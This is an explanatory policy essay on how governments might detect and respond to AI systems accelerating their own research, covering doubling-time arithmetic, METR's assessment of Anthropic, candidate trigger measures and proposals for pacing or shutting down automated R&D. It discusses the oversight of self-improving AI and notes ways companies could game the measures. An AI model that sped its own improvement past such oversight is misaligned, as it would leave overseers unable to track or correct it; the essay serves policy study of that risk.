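The reporting deadline for an AI incident such as the Hugging Face intrusion can run from the day somebody notices it. A rapid acceleration of AI research may have no such day, so a trigger for it needs either a number that somebody tracks or a person whose judgement others accept.

In an intelligence explosion, AI research speeds up because AI does more and more of it. AI systems write code, run experiments and help choose the next ones, and the better systems that result can take over more of the work. GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes years of progress compressed into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and copies of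 AI systems could add the equivalent of millions. But some tasks are hard to automate, and each extra researcher may contribute less than the last.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that self-improvement doesn't begin at one fixed moment. At Anthropic, the best documented case, it already has several possible starting dates, as Somalia's famine did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that progress has been faster since October 2025, although causes other than AI probably played a large part at first. Anthropic may also have crossed its own early warning threshold by mid-July 2026. Both findings became public on 5 November. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as AI-driven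 self-improvement. A trigger needs that definition before anyone can argue about dates.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every T months, and L months pass between the reading that should set off a response and the day the response takes effect. During that lag the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a six-month lag and a four-month doubling time:

2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

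Neither the doubling time nor the lag is extreme. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says the length of software task that AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives a doubling time of five months for cybersecurity. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated the doubling time for task length at roughly four months. As for the lag, the Federal Reserve's supervisors spent more than seven months just drafting their agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

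| Lag | Growth if T is 12 months | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

If the response has to be in place when the measure reaches 100, officials must start when it reaches 100 / 2.8, or about 35. If they could cut the lag to three months, they could wait until it reaches 59. A faster institution can therefore be more certain, because it has more evidence before it must commit.

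The calculation assumes that T stays constant, but in an intelligence explosion it would shrink. If T falls steadily from four months to two during the six-month lag, the measure grows about 4.2 times instead of 2.8. With a threshold of 35, the measure would be near 150 when the officials' response took effect. In an extreme case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes four months, the second takes two and the third takes one. The number of doublings would then grow without limit before the end of the eighth month, and no threshold would be low enough for an institution that needs eight months to respond. Real research would run into shortages of chips, data or time for experiments before that, but nobody knows how soon.

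One possible trigger is a fall in the doubling time, which would take several readings to detect. A four-month doubling time means growth of about 19 per cent a month, and if each reading could be wrong by 20 per cent, a single month's growth could not be reliably distinguished from measurement error.

### Five candidate measures

| Measure | Latest reading | Who produces it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
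| Time horizon | At least 16 hours | METR | When it tests a new model |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | Anthropic | When it chooses |
| Progress caused by AI | Overall pace roughly doubled at Anthropic, mostly because of AI | METR, from Anthropic's data | One 11-week review |
| Research compute | No regular public figure | The companies | Rarely |
| Expert judgement | Ranges from "no explosion in sight" to superintelligence within a year | Individuals | At any time |

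**Time horizons.** A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR runs the tests itself, so no developer controls the result. But the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

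The bigger problem is that the measurement has a ceiling, like the one that misled Japan's seismologists in 2011. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May 2026. If a government wanted its response in place before AI could complete a month-long project, or about 160 working hours, it would have to start well before then. With a six-month lag and a four-month doubling time, it would have to start when AI could complete tasks of around 57 hours, which METR can't yet measure reliably. Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but somebody has to write them and time skilled people doing them.

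**Research led by AI.** Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent five or six months earlier. "Led" means that people supervised the work only at a high level. This share is closer to the cause of a rapid acceleration than any test score. But Anthropic decides what counts as leading, and it used its own models to rate the work. A company could lower its share to stay below a threshold by keeping a person nominally in charge of each project, or raise it to impress investors by handing many easy projects to AI.

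The share is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Kwa similarly argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his model. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which an index of AI-led projects can miss. Two more doublings would also take the index to its maximum of 100 per cent, after which it could no longer show any acceleration.

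**Progress caused by AI.** A trigger could require AI to have doubled the pace of AI progress and sustained that pace. METR's assessment, the first serious outside attempt to measure this, relies partly on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Since October 2025, that index has grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

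Whether that counts as a doubling depends on the wording of the rule. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI on its own raised the pace to about 1.7:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4. A rule based on the total pace might barely have been triggered, but one based on AI's contribution probably would not have been.

The choice of data matters even more. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, automating more of the research could speed up progress more than the index has shown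 so far.

Outsiders could not have produced the reading because much of the evidence comes from three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer internal models. A public index would have reached the trigger point later, if at all.

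Requiring the faster pace to be "sustained" guarantees that the trigger comes late, just as requiring a certain number of deaths does for famine. If officials must wait for research to run at double speed for six months, the company will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

**Research compute.** Computing power is easier to verify than a judgement about who led a project, because it needs chips, buildings and electricity. California's SB 53 already uses training compute to decide which developers it covers. But compute measures the input to research rather than its results. If METR is right that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, a trigger based on that growth would have missed it. A better trigger would track the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. The Institute for Progress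 wants companies to publish this ratio, which almost no law now requires. Companies could still obscure it by having a researcher sign off on an AI's design.

Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and proposed using this to pace development. Companies could report perplexity often and in the same way, but it describes the first stage of training and would miss much of the improvement from later stages.

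**Expert judgement.** Experts can combine evidence that no index captures, and they can do it in a day. But their answers depend heavily on how one asks. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR found that the company as a whole was moving about twice as fast. Both could be true, because faster work on individual tasks needn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR still treated the polls as very weak evidence.

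Outside forecasters, by contrast, have underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR published its assessment, several forecasters brought their dates forward. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. But he cited METR's figure among his reasons, and experts who have all read the same report are not an independent check on it.

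### A threshold that may already have passed

Companies have put thresholds of this kind in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment as showing that the company had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

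The public heard about the possible crossing of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. A capability that doubles every four months would almost have doubled in that time. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

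The company's previous report had similar weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence was not public.

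These disagreements concern an uncertain reading and don't prove that Anthropic hid anything. The company invited METR in and shared data that no law required it to share. But the case shows that a trigger is weak when the company that would bear the consequences also takes the measurement and interprets the rule. On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its own policy. OpenAI has a similar scale and also judges its own models. *2027*, by the anonymous blogger therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI has rated its latest Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement.

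### Proposals for a trigger

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) described this kind of acceleration in July 2024, before there was evidence for it. In its scenario, a company's AI makes research two to three times as fast, and its next model makes it ten times as fast. Some employees are worried about national security but don't know whom in government to call. The paper proposes regular interviews with staff, auditors stationed inside companies, and a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It also proposes a standing unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, written plans that specify the triggers for a response, and drills to test whether these measures work.

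By October 2026, Anthropic was somewhere near the first stage of that scenario, though METR's figure covers only well-defined tasks. Most of the proposed mechanisms do not exist.

The most detailed recent plan comes from the Institute for Progress. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated research. The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to work with the companies and outside evaluators on guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk. Crossing a threshold "would trigger consideration" of moving researchers and compute from automated AI research to safety work, stronger public defences and wider use of existing AI.

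That trigger is modest, since nobody would have to stop anything, and the institute does not claim that automation is yet high enough to justify moving resources. It also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Together, these measures come close to a right to convene. A CAISI director who saw a threshold crossed could take the finding to someone able to call in the companies, without an emergency declaration or new powers. The plan does not specify what the thresholds should be or how soon the discussion must begin. If "consideration" took six months, the measure could grow 2.8 times before a decision.

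Two bills in Congress would help get the information to officials. Fist and colleagues describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, which would require a report on any internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. Companies would then have to report acceleration itself, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act's triggers depend on harm or misbehaviour. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Periodic reports suit an acceleration better than incident reports because nobody has to decide first that something has happened.

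GovAI's paper goes further and proposes that companies report the pace of progress, the extent of automation and how they divide their research spending, with auditors inside the companies to check these reports. It also suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and the option of shutting down high-stakes experiments. A speed limit would be triggered by the doubling time rather than the level of capabilities, so it would keep working as T shrinks, provided someone can measure the speed quickly enough.

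Other proposals aim to speed up the response once an alarm has been raised. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so that governments don't have to start negotiations from scratch. Its example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. A US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to agree, and it sped up the Kigali Amendment of 2016. For AI, governments would settle an agreement's scope and main obligations now and leave enforcement and cost-sharing for later. International bodies could also write protocols that need no new agreement between states. For instance, the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

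Chatham House would go further than domestic meetings and have governments prepare powers that activate automatically under conditions defined in advance. These powers, which would be subject to courts and public scrutiny, could include demanding data quickly or temporarily restricting an AI system. Automatic activation removes the delay between meeting and deciding, but also the last chance for someone to notice a wrong reading. Each of the five measures above could plausibly be wrong by enough to matter.

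### Vague triggers and lasting powers

The Cato Institute warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers routine before there is any emergency. Its argument is about US state governors but applies more widely. Many state laws let a governor declare a disaster over any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, then suspend regulations, restrict movement or commandeer private property. Michigan and Pennsylvania limited their governors' emergency powers after governors had used them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days.

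Cato therefore wants objective, verifiable findings before any declaration, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A laboratory's internal warning should not be enough by itself. Declarations should lapse unless the legislature approves them within a short period, such as 14 days, and should not unlock the most sweeping powers.

An acceleration is a hard case for that standard because any harm is still in the future and the evidence is inside a company. Under a vague law, an official could point to almost any impressive new model and claim that an acceleration had begun. The emergency powers might also last indefinitely, because an acceleration has no clear end.

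The most direct reply is to keep emergency powers out of the first trigger, which would only create a duty to meet and give a reasoned answer. That duty takes nobody's property, and an unnecessary meeting does little harm, so under the F / (F + M) rule officials could call one on weak evidence. Cato's conditions could then apply to any stronger measure. Cato says its reforms would let a governor act in the first hours of a real crisis.

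Independent findings still take time. METR needed 11 weeks, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to grow by about 55 per cent. Evaluators who already worked inside the company and had the data could update an existing measurement instead of starting a new investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators.

### Is there an explosion to detect?

Some sceptics think AI progress isn't accelerating, so such a trigger would have nothing to detect. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, sees no improvement in OpenAI's models' performance on real research tasks. According to the Institute for Progress, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The institute adds that even full automation might do no more than keep progress on its present trend if data runs short or skills in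 mathematics and coding don't carry over to messier work.

A single large improvement could also look like an acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year, and one unusually big model adds another ten at once. The index rises by twenty points that year, but by only ten the next. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit this pattern, with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise little change in pace.

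Naam wrote in September, before METR published. The unreleased models are now the best evidence against the single-jump explanation, because they kept to the faster trend. METR also saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Readers cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The conclusion also covers only one company.

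This leaves a real chance that the acceleration is small or temporary, which is a good argument against an automatic shutdown based on current measurements. There is still good reason to keep measuring, because the dispute between Naam and METR is mainly about data that only the companies hold. The Institute for Progress suggests that agreed thresholds could help people who disagree about the forecast. Someone who expects no explosion gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if one begins.

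### Could the alarm start a race?

A trigger might cause the danger it is meant to prevent. If the US government announced that an American company had crossed a threshold for explosive progress, rival companies would learn that the method works, and China's leaders would learn that they might soon be far behind. GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A company close to the threshold might also hurry to finish its next model before anyone could intervene. And a company that measured its own progress honestly would activate the trigger first, while less careful companies carried on.

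McCandlish defended the redactions with a version of this argument. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he writes that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He acknowledges that the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

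The published assessment suggests that the two kinds of information can be separated. Anthropic let METR publish the estimate of 1.9 but withheld the details behind it. Officials deciding whether to meet need to know the pace and have some assurance that the figure is right. Evaluators or CAISI could give them both in confidence. Some risk would remain, because the figure alone changed many forecasts and may also encourage competitors. If officials received the figure privately, the public also could not tell whether they had ignored it.

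A confidential meeting that includes every leading developer would avoid singling out the one that reported first, but it would not address developers in China. The Institute for Progress proposes using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them, so that both governments would know beforehand what a crossed threshold means. Without that shared understanding, if the US reported over the new incident channel that an American company's research had suddenly doubled in speed, Chinese officials could interpret the message as a warning or as a boast.
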